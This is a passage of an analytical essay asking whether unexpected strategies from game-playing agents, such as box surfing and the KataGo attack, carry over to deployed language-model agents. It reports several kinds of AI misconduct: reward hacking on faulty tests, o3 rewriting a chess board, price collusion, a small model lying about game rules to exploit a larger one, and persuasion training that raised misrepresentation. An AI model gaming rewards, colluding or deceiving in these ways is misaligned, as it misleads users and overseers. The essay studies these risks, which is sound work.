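The calculation assumes that the opponent can bring about the bad situation and recognise success, and that the operator does nothing in the meantime. If the operator notices the strange requests and cuts the opponent off after 1,000 of them, the blind guesser's chance falls back to 9.5%. This defence fails if the opponent practises on a private copy of the model, where the operator can't see the requests.

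### Where adaptation happens when the weights are fixed

The model's weights stay fixed in an ordinary deployment, so the shared-structure argument requires an account of what adapts. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum essay, distinguishes pursuing learned goals from acquiring new ones. An agent still selects actions that serve the goals it has learned after its training cut-off, but only an agent that learns continually also keeps acquiring new goals. Adaptation can still enter a deployment through four channels, which differ greatly in speed and strength.

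#### Reinforcement learning before release

Training is the strongest channel because it changes the weights over a very large number of attempts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from another model. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that satisfies them anyway earns more reward than one that only writes correct code. Training then strengthens whatever in the network led to satisfying the wrong tests, and the deployed model keeps this specification exploit.

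Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries during training. The same essay suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying some exploits that would have been rewarded, and so stay closer to their pretrained behaviour. This training stops when the model is released, but behaviour it instilled can still appear for the first time months later, in response to an unusual request.

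#### In-context adaptation

Change through context is much faster and can happen within one conversation. Researchers disagree about what drives it. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) gave a language model a task, scored its answer, and repeated the task with all earlier answers and scores in the context. Performance improved on problems ranging from science experiments to olympiad mathematics. The paper concludes that the model maximizes the score while it works, as a reinforcement learning algorithm would. If that is right, a fixed-weight agent with a memory contains a small version of the optimizer found in the games.

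Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this by altering the scores. They too found that models improved as past attempts accumulated in the context. But the improvement barely changed when they gave random scores or left the scores out, and most of it remained when they reversed the scores so that the worst attempts looked best. In a further test with six models and a fixed set of past attempts, only 14 of 360 combinations of model and task showed an improvement that depended on correct scores.

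The models were mostly copying. Without a memory, one model's programs matched one of a set of earlier attempts 16.3% of the time by chance, and showing it those attempts raised the figure to 34.3%. Matches to the lowest-scoring attempts increased more than matches to the highest-scoring ones. By the researchers' measure, an attempt's score had about 14% as much effect as the attempt itself.

These results are better evidence about the mechanism than an improvement curve alone, because imitation and reward-seeking can produce the same curve. However, they come from small and mid-sized models using raw records of past attempts, whereas many deployed agents write themselves summaries and lessons. A stronger model may also make better use of a score. For the models tested, in-context adaptation looks like a weak way to discover strategies but a fairly good way to spread them. Pierucci, Prandi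 and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, point out that in a group of agents, one agent's output becomes another's input. A mistake in a shared memory could therefore spread by imitation even if it never earned any agent a reward. This would be a surprise with a different cause from box surfing.

#### Selection by operators and markets

Operators keep the prompts, models and arrangements of agents that seem to work and drop the rest, and customers do something similar when they change suppliers. Leibo and colleagues give a reason to count this as adaptation. They use the term "adaptive unit" for an evolving species, a learning agent and a changing human society, because many of the same principles apply to all three. Applying the idea to the market for AI agents goes a step further and is again a reconstruction.

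The process takes days to months and involves few trials. An operator who compared 20 set-ups every month would try 240 in a year, whereas box surfing took hundreds of millions of games to appear. But the operator starts from set-ups that people designed to work, and one choice can affect thousands of agents at once. *The behavioral selection model* considers a related process inside AI companies, where developers test a model on evaluations kept out of training, then adjust the training and try again. This is meant to remove bad behaviour, but it can also favour models that behave well only in the situations the developers test. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this kind of selection is, so the case that it matters rests on plausibility.

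#### Later training on recorded behaviour

When a developer trains the next version of a model on records from deployment, the feedback loop seen in the games returns. Customers and other agents respond to one version, their responses shape the next, and the new version changes what they respond to. Cursor's five-hour cycle for its coding model is a fast example. Most retraining is slower, but it changes the weights and can in principle have as strong an effect as the training before release. In a comment on *The behavioral selection model*, a reader notes that continual learning makes prediction harder, because if selection never stops, forecasters have to specify which moment in the deployment they are predicting.

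There is also an indirect route, since text about earlier chatbots ends up in the pretraining data for later ones. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), this text appears to influence how current assistants behave. The process takes months or years, and no one controls it closely.

#### When only the other side learns

Even if all four channels are weak, a deployed model could still be defeated the way KataGo was, because its opponent can be the one that learns. Weis and colleagues produced this situation with small networks, not language models, playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They first trained an agent against many simple opponents, until it could identify its opponent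 within a 100-round game and adjust. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it.

The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by exploiting its readiness to adjust, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. A policy that never adjusted could not have been steered this way. In-context adaptation can therefore be a weakness as well as a source of new behaviour, though this result does not show whether language models can be exploited in the same way.

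When two extortionate agents trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. Agents that trained against a mix of simple opponents and other learners also came to cooperate, while agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. The outcome depended on the choice of training partners, which would have been difficult to guess from the rules of the game.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

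Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it is usually wrong to describe trained agents as wanting reward. In the training methods Turner discusses, which include the common policy-gradient methods, reward makes the actions before it more likely in similar situations. The agent doesn't need to think about reward for this to happen. People often describe the game results as cases of agents that wanted reward and found a clever way to get it. If that description is right, a deployed agent might keep looking for clever ways to get reward.

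Turner gives the example of a robot that earns reward when a person presses a button after it has put rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens whatever made the robot notice rubbish and pick it up, but doesn't automatically make it care about the button. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, and doubts that reinforcement learning will typically produce one. On this view, even selecting agents for high reward doesn't guarantee reward optimizers, since evolution selected humans for leaving descendants and humans care about many other things.

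Others think this underrates reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, reports a reply by the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Programs that plan ahead support this claim best. The further ahead a chess program like AlphaZero searches, the more its choice of move depends on who actually wins and the less on heuristics such as valuing captured pieces.

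*The behavioral selection model* takes a position between the two. It argues that three kinds of agent would do very well in training: one that pursues reward, one that gains high reward as a means to some quite different long-term aim, and one with the right bundle of narrow habits. A developer may not be able to tell from training behaviour alone which kind they have. Turner also acknowledged not having analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. This is a large gap here, because such a model has already been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before it receives any reward.

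Much of the shared-structure argument holds whether or not trained agents pursue reward. The seekers did not need to care about reward to learn box surfing, since the updates favoured it anyway. But the distinction matters once the weights are frozen. An agent that has learned a habit of satisfying faulty tests will repeat it on similar tests, whereas an agent that pursues a high score may look for a new trick when the old one stops working. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour in deployment, depending on what motivated it. We cannot tell from game records which kind of agent a language model is.

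### How much the differences matter

#### Human-like priors

Marks and colleagues develop the sceptics' point about training on human writing. They argue that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many kinds of character, and that later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, dangerous behaviour should come from recognisable traits, such as ambition or resentment, and be easier to anticipate than the strategies of a network trained without human examples. They cite the fact that assistants sometimes refer to "our ancestors", and evidence that a model uses the same internal representations for the assistant as for characters in its training text.

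A recognisable human trait can still appear unexpectedly. Marks and colleagues discuss models that learned to write insecure code and then expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Their theory can explain this, since a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, but other researchers had found the result surprising. Groups of models can also fail in human ways. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that language-model sellers could drift into keeping prices high together. Humans also form cartels, but this behaviour can still be a problem for an operator who didn't plan for it.

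The prior may also weaken as reinforcement learning increases. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of it would give models more opportunity to develop goal-directed behaviour that does not derive from human characters. They had not noticed their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded such training, but they are uncertain whether that will last. The difference between game-playing agents and language models therefore seems real, and it is a reason to expect fewer alien strategies from language models, though it is much weaker evidence against surprises of a human kind.

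#### Broad training and instructions

The sceptics' contrast between simple game rewards and instructions in ordinary language applies mainly to specification exploits. Their argument, as reconstructed here, is that these exploits become less likely because a model with broad training and plain instructions has much more information about the intended task than the literal reward provides.

Instructions affect what training teaches. Marks and colleagues report that when the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the model that learned to write it did not become malicious elsewhere. But *The behavioral selection model* describes how training works against obedience if disobeying an instruction sometimes earns more reward. Huang and colleagues found that warnings against collusion were often not enough when collusion was still rewarded and nothing in the environment prevented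 it.

The effect of training on a broad range of tasks is also ambiguous. Turner suggests that such training reinforces each skill only on the tasks that use it, but could reinforce an interest in reward on every task. Turner adds that the same is true of an interest in doing the rewarded activities, so variety alone doesn't determine what an agent learns to pursue.

#### Few interactions

No company is likely to run one workflow 380 million times, and each run costs money and may affect real people. Even the 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged over the Navier–Stokes problem are less than 1% of that number, and exchanging a message does not update any weights. This objection to the idea that deployed agents will rediscover everything by trial and error is hard to answer.

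However, the number of trials needed depends on the starting point. Suppose a useful trick takes ten correct steps in a row, with 100 options at each. An agent choosing at random succeeds once in 10^20 attempts, while a pretrained model that picks the right step half the time succeeds about once in 1,000. These numbers are again invented, but they illustrate how knowledge can substitute for practice. Human-like priors make very strange tricks less likely, but they make tricks that a knowledgeable person might think of much easier to find. Attackers can also do most of their practising elsewhere and need only one success against the real system.

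#### Open environments

People usually expect more surprises in a deployment than in a game because a deployment allows more possible moves, but having more moves also makes any particular trick harder to find. Leibo and colleagues observe that the more complex a useful behaviour is, the less likely it is to arise by chance, and that the difficulty grows exponentially when two or more agents have to discover it together. If one agent has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a ten-step trick on one attempt, the chance that two agents acting independently would both complete it is about 1 in a million.

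Pretraining makes this search easier for language models, much as imitating human games did for AlphaStar. Agents can also share what they find through messages, so the second agent doesn't have to discover it independently. The search is hardest for joint strategies that nobody has written about and that bring no benefit until every part is in place.

Operators can also change the environment. Pierucci and colleagues emphasise that who can see which messages, what agents remember and in what order they act are all design choices. A company can close a shared memory or require a person's approval, much as OpenAI used a penalty to stop the hiders from running endlessly. But it can fix only the problems it has noticed, in the parts of the system it controls. When a system spans several companies, each one controls less of it and notices fewer of its problems.

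## When a finding in one system supports a claim about another

Any two systems differ in many ways, and most of the differences don't affect a given result, so listing the differences between games and deployments can't settle whether a finding carries over. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a chemical on rats to learn what it does to people, and so do governments that copy a policy from another country. Philosophers of science call this kind of inference extrapolation, and their work helps show which claims about deployments the findings from games can support.

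### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume that a result also holds in the target, the system we want to know about, unless we know of a reason it shouldn't. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and social science. Reviewing the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott points out the strange consequence that extrapolation is easiest to justify when we know least about the target, because we then know of few relevant differences.

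It would be better to check first that the model and the target work in the same way, but a researcher who knew the target well enough to check would hardly need the model. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle and proposes comparative process tracing as a way out. The researcher works out the steps that lead from cause to effect in the model, then compares the two systems at the steps where the target is most likely to differ. If any important difference earlier in the chain would show up at a later step, comparing the later step is enough.

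Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mould that can contaminate groundnuts. It causes liver cancer in rats, but a standard strain of laboratory mouse developed no tumours even at 150,000 parts per billion. People exposed to it have a higher risk of liver cancer, but it would be unethical to run the experiment that would show whether aflatoxin is the cause. So researchers needed to know whether humans respond to aflatoxin more like rats or more like mice.

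*Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) describes two steps in how the liver processes aflatoxin. Enzymes first turn it into an epoxide, an unstable compound that can attach to DNA. Other enzymes can then neutralize the epoxide by joining it to glutathione, a small molecule found in cells. Mouse liver preparations make the epoxide nearly twice as fast as rat ones and about five times as fast as human ones. But mouse liver is also about 50 times as active as rat liver at neutralizing it, and in one comparison, the amount of aflatoxin bound to DNA in mouse liver was 1.2% of the amount in rat liver. Human liver has little or no measurable neutralizing activity, so humans are more like rats at this second step, which matters most. A researcher who compared only the first step would wrongly expect mice to be in the most danger.

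Experiments that interfered with this step support the explanation. When researchers depleted the glutathione in mice, DNA binding rose 30-fold. Mice that lack the gene for the main detoxifying enzyme become sensitive to aflatoxin's liver damage, according to *NRF2 and the Ambiguous Consequences of Its Activation during Initiation*. But *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes* (2023) reports that whole liver cells from rats and mice joined the epoxide to glutathione about equally well, yet the rat cells had far more DNA damage. Human cells did it poorly or not at all, so the evidence supports the conclusion about humans better than the explanation for rats.

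The same method applies to the games. The cyclic attack on KataGo needed many attempts against a fixed opponent, feedback from those attempts, and a way to recreate the kind of position that the opponent misjudged. A language-model deployment is most likely to differ in how many attempts an attacker gets and how much the attacker learns from each. An investigator can check both without knowing whether an attack would succeed, so the reasoning isn't circular. The KataGo result is a better candidate for carrying over than box surfing, which needed long training that most deployed models don't get while in use.

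A finding may not carry over even when the mechanisms match closely, because the target system may contain something extra. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* gives the example of TGN1412, an antibody that acts on a receptor shared by monkeys and humans. It did no visible harm to monkeys, but human volunteers given one five-hundredth of the safe monkey dose had a catastrophic immune reaction. A likely reason is that a type of human immune cell carries the receptor and its monkey equivalent doesn't. A deployment can also have extra parts, such as a person who must approve each payment and so blocks an attack, or access to a bank account that makes a successful attack much worse.

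### "It works somewhere" and "it will work for us"

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright studies the same problem in public policy. *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) separates three claims that people often confuse: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good experiment can establish only the first.

Cartwright's main example is a nutrition project in Tamil Nadu, India, that taught mothers to feed their children better and supplied extra food. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. Bangladesh then copied the project. Six years later, malnutrition was as common in the project areas as elsewhere, although caregivers there had learned more about nutrition. Families often gave the child the project's food instead of the usual meal,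 which went to someone else. In rural Bangladesh, men also did the shopping, and in a sizeable minority of households the mother-in-law ran the women's side of the home.

Cartwright writes the effect of a policy on each person as

Y = a + bX + W

where Y is the outcome, X is the policy, W is the contribution of other causes, and b stands for the support factors that X needs in order to work. A trial that compares people who get the policy with people who don't measures the average of b. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 4 in households where the mother controls the food and 0 in the rest. If 75% of households are of the first kind, the average effect is 3. If only 10% are, it is 0.4, even though the same equation holds in both places.

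Cartwright also describes the failure in terms of levels of abstraction. It may be true in both countries that a child eats better when the person who controls the food learns about nutrition. That person was usually the mother in Tamil Nadu but often wasn't in Bangladesh. The phrase "another agent" can mislead in the same way. In hide-and-seek, the other team's agents were always rivals that adapted. In a deployment, another agent may be a subagent that returns a report and stops, and a patient human fraudster may be much more like a seeker than that subagent is.

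Conversely, very different things can follow the same principle. Galileo measured the effect of gravity on balls rolling down slopes, and a century later Euler could use the same constant for cannonballs. So the narrowness of Go is not in itself a reason to dismiss findings from it. But Cartwright warns that an experiment can only measure such a constant, and that the reason to believe one exists has to come from elsewhere, usually from theory. The hide-and-seek agents' mixed results on new tasks don't help show whether different systems share a principle, since they concern how far one network's skills transferred.

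### Four claims that the games might support

People who cite the game record may be making any of four claims about deployments, each of which generally needs more evidence than the one before:

1. Surprises like those in the games are possible.
2. A particular mechanism, such as competition with an adaptive counterpart, produces them.
3. They are frequent.
4. They are severe.

One well-documented case from a deployment would prove that such surprises can happen there. Games can't provide that case, but KataGo undermines one reason for doubt, the assumption that a system that beats every ordinary tester has no elementary blind spots.

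To show that a mechanism is responsible, researchers need a comparison in which little else changes. For instance, they could give the same agents the same tasks and number of attempts, once with a counterpart that adapts and once with a frozen copy of it. If unforeseen behaviour is just as common with the frozen copy, the adaptation isn't causing it. They also need to check each step of the explanation. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, objects that Steel's method can show that a cause has an effect in the target without showing how, since several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Language-model agents that all adopt an odd habit might have learned that it improves their results, as agents in games do, or might simply have copied one another.

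The record of surprises in game-playing systems doesn't show how frequent they are, because it has no denominator. To measure frequency, researchers would have to count surprises per thousand deployments, or per hour of agents' work, using a definition fixed in advance and a sample that nobody chose for being interesting. They would also need the rate for agents working alone, as a baseline.

Judging severity requires records of what was lost, how soon the operators noticed, and whether they could undo the damage. Frequency is not a measure of severity, since a thousand harmless oddities may matter less than one emptied bank account. Box surfing harmed nobody, so the games offer almost no evidence about severity.

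### How far findings in machine learning have generalized

Jacob Steinhardt argued for both caution and confidence in a series of posts called *More Is Different for AI*. In *future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) takes up the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. For example, uranium sets off a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed tightly together. In machine learning, larger models turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few examples in their context. Changes like this make it risky to extend a trend from small systems to large ones. By the same reasoning, a hide-and-seek arena with at most six agents may be a poor guide to a system with thousands.

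Elsewhere in the series, Steinhardt argues that particular findings still often survive such changes. One is that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a network misjudges them. Researchers discovered this in 2013, and Steinhardt knew of no network since then that was immune, despite large changes in how developers built and trained networks. The main partial remedy, training on adversarial examples, had also stayed the same.

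The weakness in KataGo, which further training also repaired only partly, seems related to these. If it is, the case for expecting such weaknesses in language models rests on much broader evidence than Go alone. Steinhardt's examples include no comparable evidence for new strategies like box surfing.

Steinhardt also points to biologists who chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues at the time thought these viruses were too simple to teach them much. Many of the findings also held for humans. One objection is that these biologists already knew a good deal about humans and could look for shared mechanisms, whereas an alien who had seen only bacteria might conclude that people reproduce by splitting in two. This is a good objection to forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built yet, but it is weaker here because language-model deployments exist and researchers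 can examine them.

### The case against relying on anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of how AI researchers collect evidence. It compares research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Much of its criticism applies to any collection of surprising behaviour. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of real language, although nobody had worked out how often such a combination would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but only repeated a request for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

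Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in AI research: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations. In one study, language models played chess against a strong program, and the researchers counted how often the models "hacked" the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is hard to dismiss. But the definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. Calling a result a "surprise" carries the same risk, because it depends on what people expected, and they rarely record their expectations beforehand.

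*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al.) similarly criticises claims that groups of language models show "emergent" behaviour. It argues that researchers typically let a system run and report whatever looks interesting, without an agreed definition of emergence or a test that could prove the claim wrong.

The main game studies hold up fairly well against these criticisms. Wang and colleagues counted wins over many games and tested their explanation of the weakness, and Baker and colleagues varied the training set-up. The bigger problem is that projects whose agents learn nothing odd attract little attention. This hardly affects the claim that surprises can happen, but it makes the well-known studies nearly useless for estimating how often they do.

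Some researchers would reply that anecdotes are good enough when the worst case is very bad. Summerfield and colleagues answer that letting the stakes influence how one judges evidence encourages groupthink and confirmation bias. One can respect both points by estimating the probability of harm separately from deciding what to do about it. A drug regulator may reject a drug on a reasonable suspicion of harm without believing that harm is certain. Likewise, an operator can limit how much an agent may spend because an expensive surprise is possible, while admitting that nobody knows how likely one is.

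### How much the game record should change one's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows why evidence from games may deserve only modest weight. Let M be the hypothesis that a general mechanism makes surprises more likely in games and deployments alike, and let R be the rival hypothesis that the game surprises came from conditions peculiar to games. Bayes' rule says how evidence E should change the odds between them:

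new odds = old odds × P(E | M) / P(E | R)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Suppose M and R start at even odds, and a game record like the real one has a 90% chance of appearing if M is true and a 60% chance if R is true. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 in favor of M, and the probability of M rises from 50% to only 60%. The increase is small because surprises in games are also likely if R is true.

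Now suppose researchers run controlled experiments on language models and find surprises, a result with a 60% chance under M and a 10% chance under R. The ratio of these chances is 6, which raises the odds of M to 9 to 1 and its probability to 90%. The language-model evidence counts for more because the chance of surprises there differs more between the two hypotheses. In general, the closer a system is to a deployment, the fewer differences between them could explain a surprise away under R. M is only a claim about a mechanism, though, so even if it has a 90% probability, surprises could still be rare or harmless.

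Poor methods weaken the evidence. If researchers would have found and reported something striking under either hypothesis, the ratio of 6 might fall to 1.5, and the final probability would be about 69%. One also can't multiply by 1.5 again for every new game. Ten games would then raise the odds to almost 58 to 1, even though most of them would produce surprises anyway if R is right about what games have in common. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* makes the related point that a result that appears in very different species is unlikely to come from a quirk of any one of them.

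Closer evidence can also lower the probability. If the language-model experiments found no surprises, the probability of M would fall from 60% to 40%, because on the same numbers that result has a 40% chance under M and a 90% chance under R. But a negative result needs as much scrutiny as a positive one. The first statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, had almost no effect in rats, and its developer nearly abandoned it. Rats turned out to compensate by making more of the enzyme that the drug blocks. The drug worked in hens, dogs and monkeys, and it lowered cholesterol by 20–40% in human trials in 1978, according to *Akira Endo*, a profile of its discoverer. An experiment that finds no surprises in language-model agents could be similarly misleading if, for example, the agents had too few attempts to find anything.

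## Language models trained with or against other agents

Box surfing took about 380 million games of hide-and-seek to appear. The published experiments that train language models on play or competition are tiny by comparison, and they mostly use models with four to eight billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. But in these experiments, as in the games, the agent's weights change in response to its opponents or audience, which is an important difference from most deployments.

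### Self-play in small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (which uses three cards), and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, and a prompt specified which player it was. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then its move. The winning side earned +1 and the losing side −1, with no reward for anything else. Each update therefore made everything the winner had written, including its reasoning, a little more likely.

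The researchers used the games to try to improve reasoning in general. They trained for 400 steps with 128 samples per step. This raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning, although the training included no such problems. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Self-play produced much smaller gains in models that had already received more training, with 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a model already trained to reason.

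These results concern transfer learning, so they don't show whether surprises from games also occur in deployments. Liu and colleagues' comparison of opponents is more relevant. When a model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than in self-play and then levelled off. They conclude that the model had found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model won only 51–52% of games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, as expected when the opponent is also improving. This fits Leibo and colleagues' account of why a learning rival keeps supplying useful problems, and extends it to language models, at least in toy games.

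Something did go wrong that nobody had asked for. With a standard training method, the models gradually stopped reasoning. Their written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until they were producing little more than a bare move such as "bet", and their average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and trace it to noisy updates. Part of the noise comes from the fact that a player's result depends on its seat as well as its play. The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, for example, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. Their remedy keeps a running average b of the reward for each role in each game, and trains on the difference from that average:

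b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

R is the reward, α controls how slowly the average b changes, and A replaces R in the update. If the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, b settles near 0.4, so a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. With this correction, the models kept reasoning at length.

Thinking collapse was a breakdown of the training procedure, not an exploit or a new strategy, since the model gained no extra reward by giving up on reasoning. Liu and colleagues don't describe any strange strategies in the games themselves, but this is only weak evidence against carry-over, because noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker leave almost no room for new strategies and the whole run used only about 51,000 samples.

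Richer games leave more room for unexpected strategies, but a language model may learn less from winning and losing them. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) trained models on games in which players with hidden roles must work out who is on which side and influence a vote. Models trained only on the final result did not reliably learn these skills. They did better when the researchers added separate training signals for reading other players and for influencing them. If this is typical, language models may need more guidance than the hide-and-seek agents did, and the strategies they find will depend more on what the researchers chose to reward.

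### Greed in social dilemmas

The sceptics' argument from human-like priors can be tested. Small networks that learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma from scratch tend to end up always defecting, a result that goes back to the 1990s. A language model might behave better because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness and trust before it plays its first round. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

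The experiments used three two-player games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In another, players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, also let the players talk. In each round, each player privately received rock, paper or scissors. Coins were worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. After each player had sent a message, both said how many of the ten coins they wanted. If the requests added up to more than ten, the game divided the coins in proportion to the requests.

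The pair does best when both players are honest about their hands and whoever values the coins more takes all ten. That player gets 100 points and the other gets none, but the hands even out over many rounds, so each averages 50. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so the average is 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play in three games, rewarding each player for its own points. All of the models became greedy in every game, though some Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while first. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins, which left them with the greedy average of 27.5. Agents trained to maximize the two players' combined points averaged 49.9 with each other, but against the greedy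 agents they earned 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

The work on small networks gave the researchers reason to expect this, and greed is a very familiar human pattern. The result still weakens one version of the sceptics' argument, because the models began with cooperative habits learned from people and a fairly short period of ordinary reinforcement learning removed them. A human-like prior may offer little protection when a developer keeps training agents on their own results in a shared system. Most deployed models don't learn this way, and the prior could matter much more for them.

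#### A small model against a frozen large one

In another experiment, which closely resembles the attack on KataGo, Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and trained a much smaller Qwen model with 7 billion weights to play Trust-and-Split against it. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to gain at the large model's expense, and the gap kept widening.

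One of its methods was to misstate the rules of rock-paper-scissors. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS went along with this. The same pattern of exploitation appeared in a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model.

The weakness is as elementary as KataGo's, because a child could spot the false claim. As with KataGo, a learning opponent exposed it. The researchers were looking for exploitation, so only its form could have surprised them, and they don't record what they had predicted. Bluffing about the rules is an old trick, so this form is much less strange than the ring of Go stones in the KataGo attack.

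Both victims ran at a low reasoning setting and are well behind the best models of late 2026. A model that thought for longer might check the claim before accepting it. The experiment shows that a far weaker opponent can, through training, find a blind spot in a frozen language model, but not how many such blind spots today's strongest models have.

#### Training agents to return favours

Piche and colleagues also tried to train agents that cooperate without being easy victims, using a method called Advantage Alignment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at time t becomes more likely in proportion to its advantage, A¹, which measures how much better things went for the agent than its average. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

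A¹(t) + βγ A²(t) × [sum over earlier times k of γ^(t−k) A¹(k)]

where A² is the other player's advantage, γ is a number below 1 that gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done lately. If it has done well, the extra term reinforces actions that also help the other player. If it has done badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the other player. Suppose, ignoring the weights, that the agent was 2 points below average last round and its current action costs the other player 3. The extra term is (−3) × (−2) = +6, so training strengthens the retaliation.

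Agents trained this way mostly cooperated with each other and punished greed. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy scored higher. The method is fragile, though. Two of the eight Qwen runs still produced greedy agents, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, degenerated into malformed text. The trained agents also took some advantage of partners who cooperated unconditionally, averaging 44.9 points in Trust-and-Split to their partners' 37.1.

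A different remedy is to vary the training partners. The Google study by Weis and colleagues did this with the small prisoner's dilemma networks described earlier, which used no language, although VentureBeat presented the study as a way to make language-model agents cooperate. The networks played half their games against another learner and the rest against simple opponents defined by five random numbers, which set the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

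Cooperation in this set-up depended on the agents not knowing whom they were playing. When the researchers told them in advance, cooperation collapsed into mutual defection. An agent that already knew its opponent had no need to learn to adjust during a game, and this readiness to adjust had let two learners push each other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues had predicted the collapse from their theory and ran the test to check it, though many engineers would probably have expected more information to help.

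One of their results looks more like an adversarial policy. An attacker trained against one of the frozen agents made about 1.25 points per round, compared with the 1 point each player gets from steady mutual cooperation. Because the attacker played irregularly, the researchers suspected a complex adversarial strategy rather than plain extortion.

Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could get the cooperative results with standard reinforcement learning methods. The language-model evidence makes this uncertain. Piche and colleagues used one of the methods he named, and their models became greedy, even when they also played against older copies of themselves. But older copies are much less varied than random opponents, so this isn't a direct test of the idea.

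### Competing for an audience

Businesses are more likely to train a model on what customers respond to than on a prisoner's dilemma. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulates this for sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 real products. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, read both pitches and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were instructed to stay truthful.

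The trained models usually became more persuasive. The highest win rate for a trained model against its original version was 57.5%. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. Misconduct increased in nine of the ten pairings of model and misconduct type, according to a GPT-4o checker whose accuracy people had tested. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed a reported death toll of "at least 78" to 80.

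The study's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. This refers to the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation, which rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The same training lowered Llama's share from 7.78% to 5.53%.

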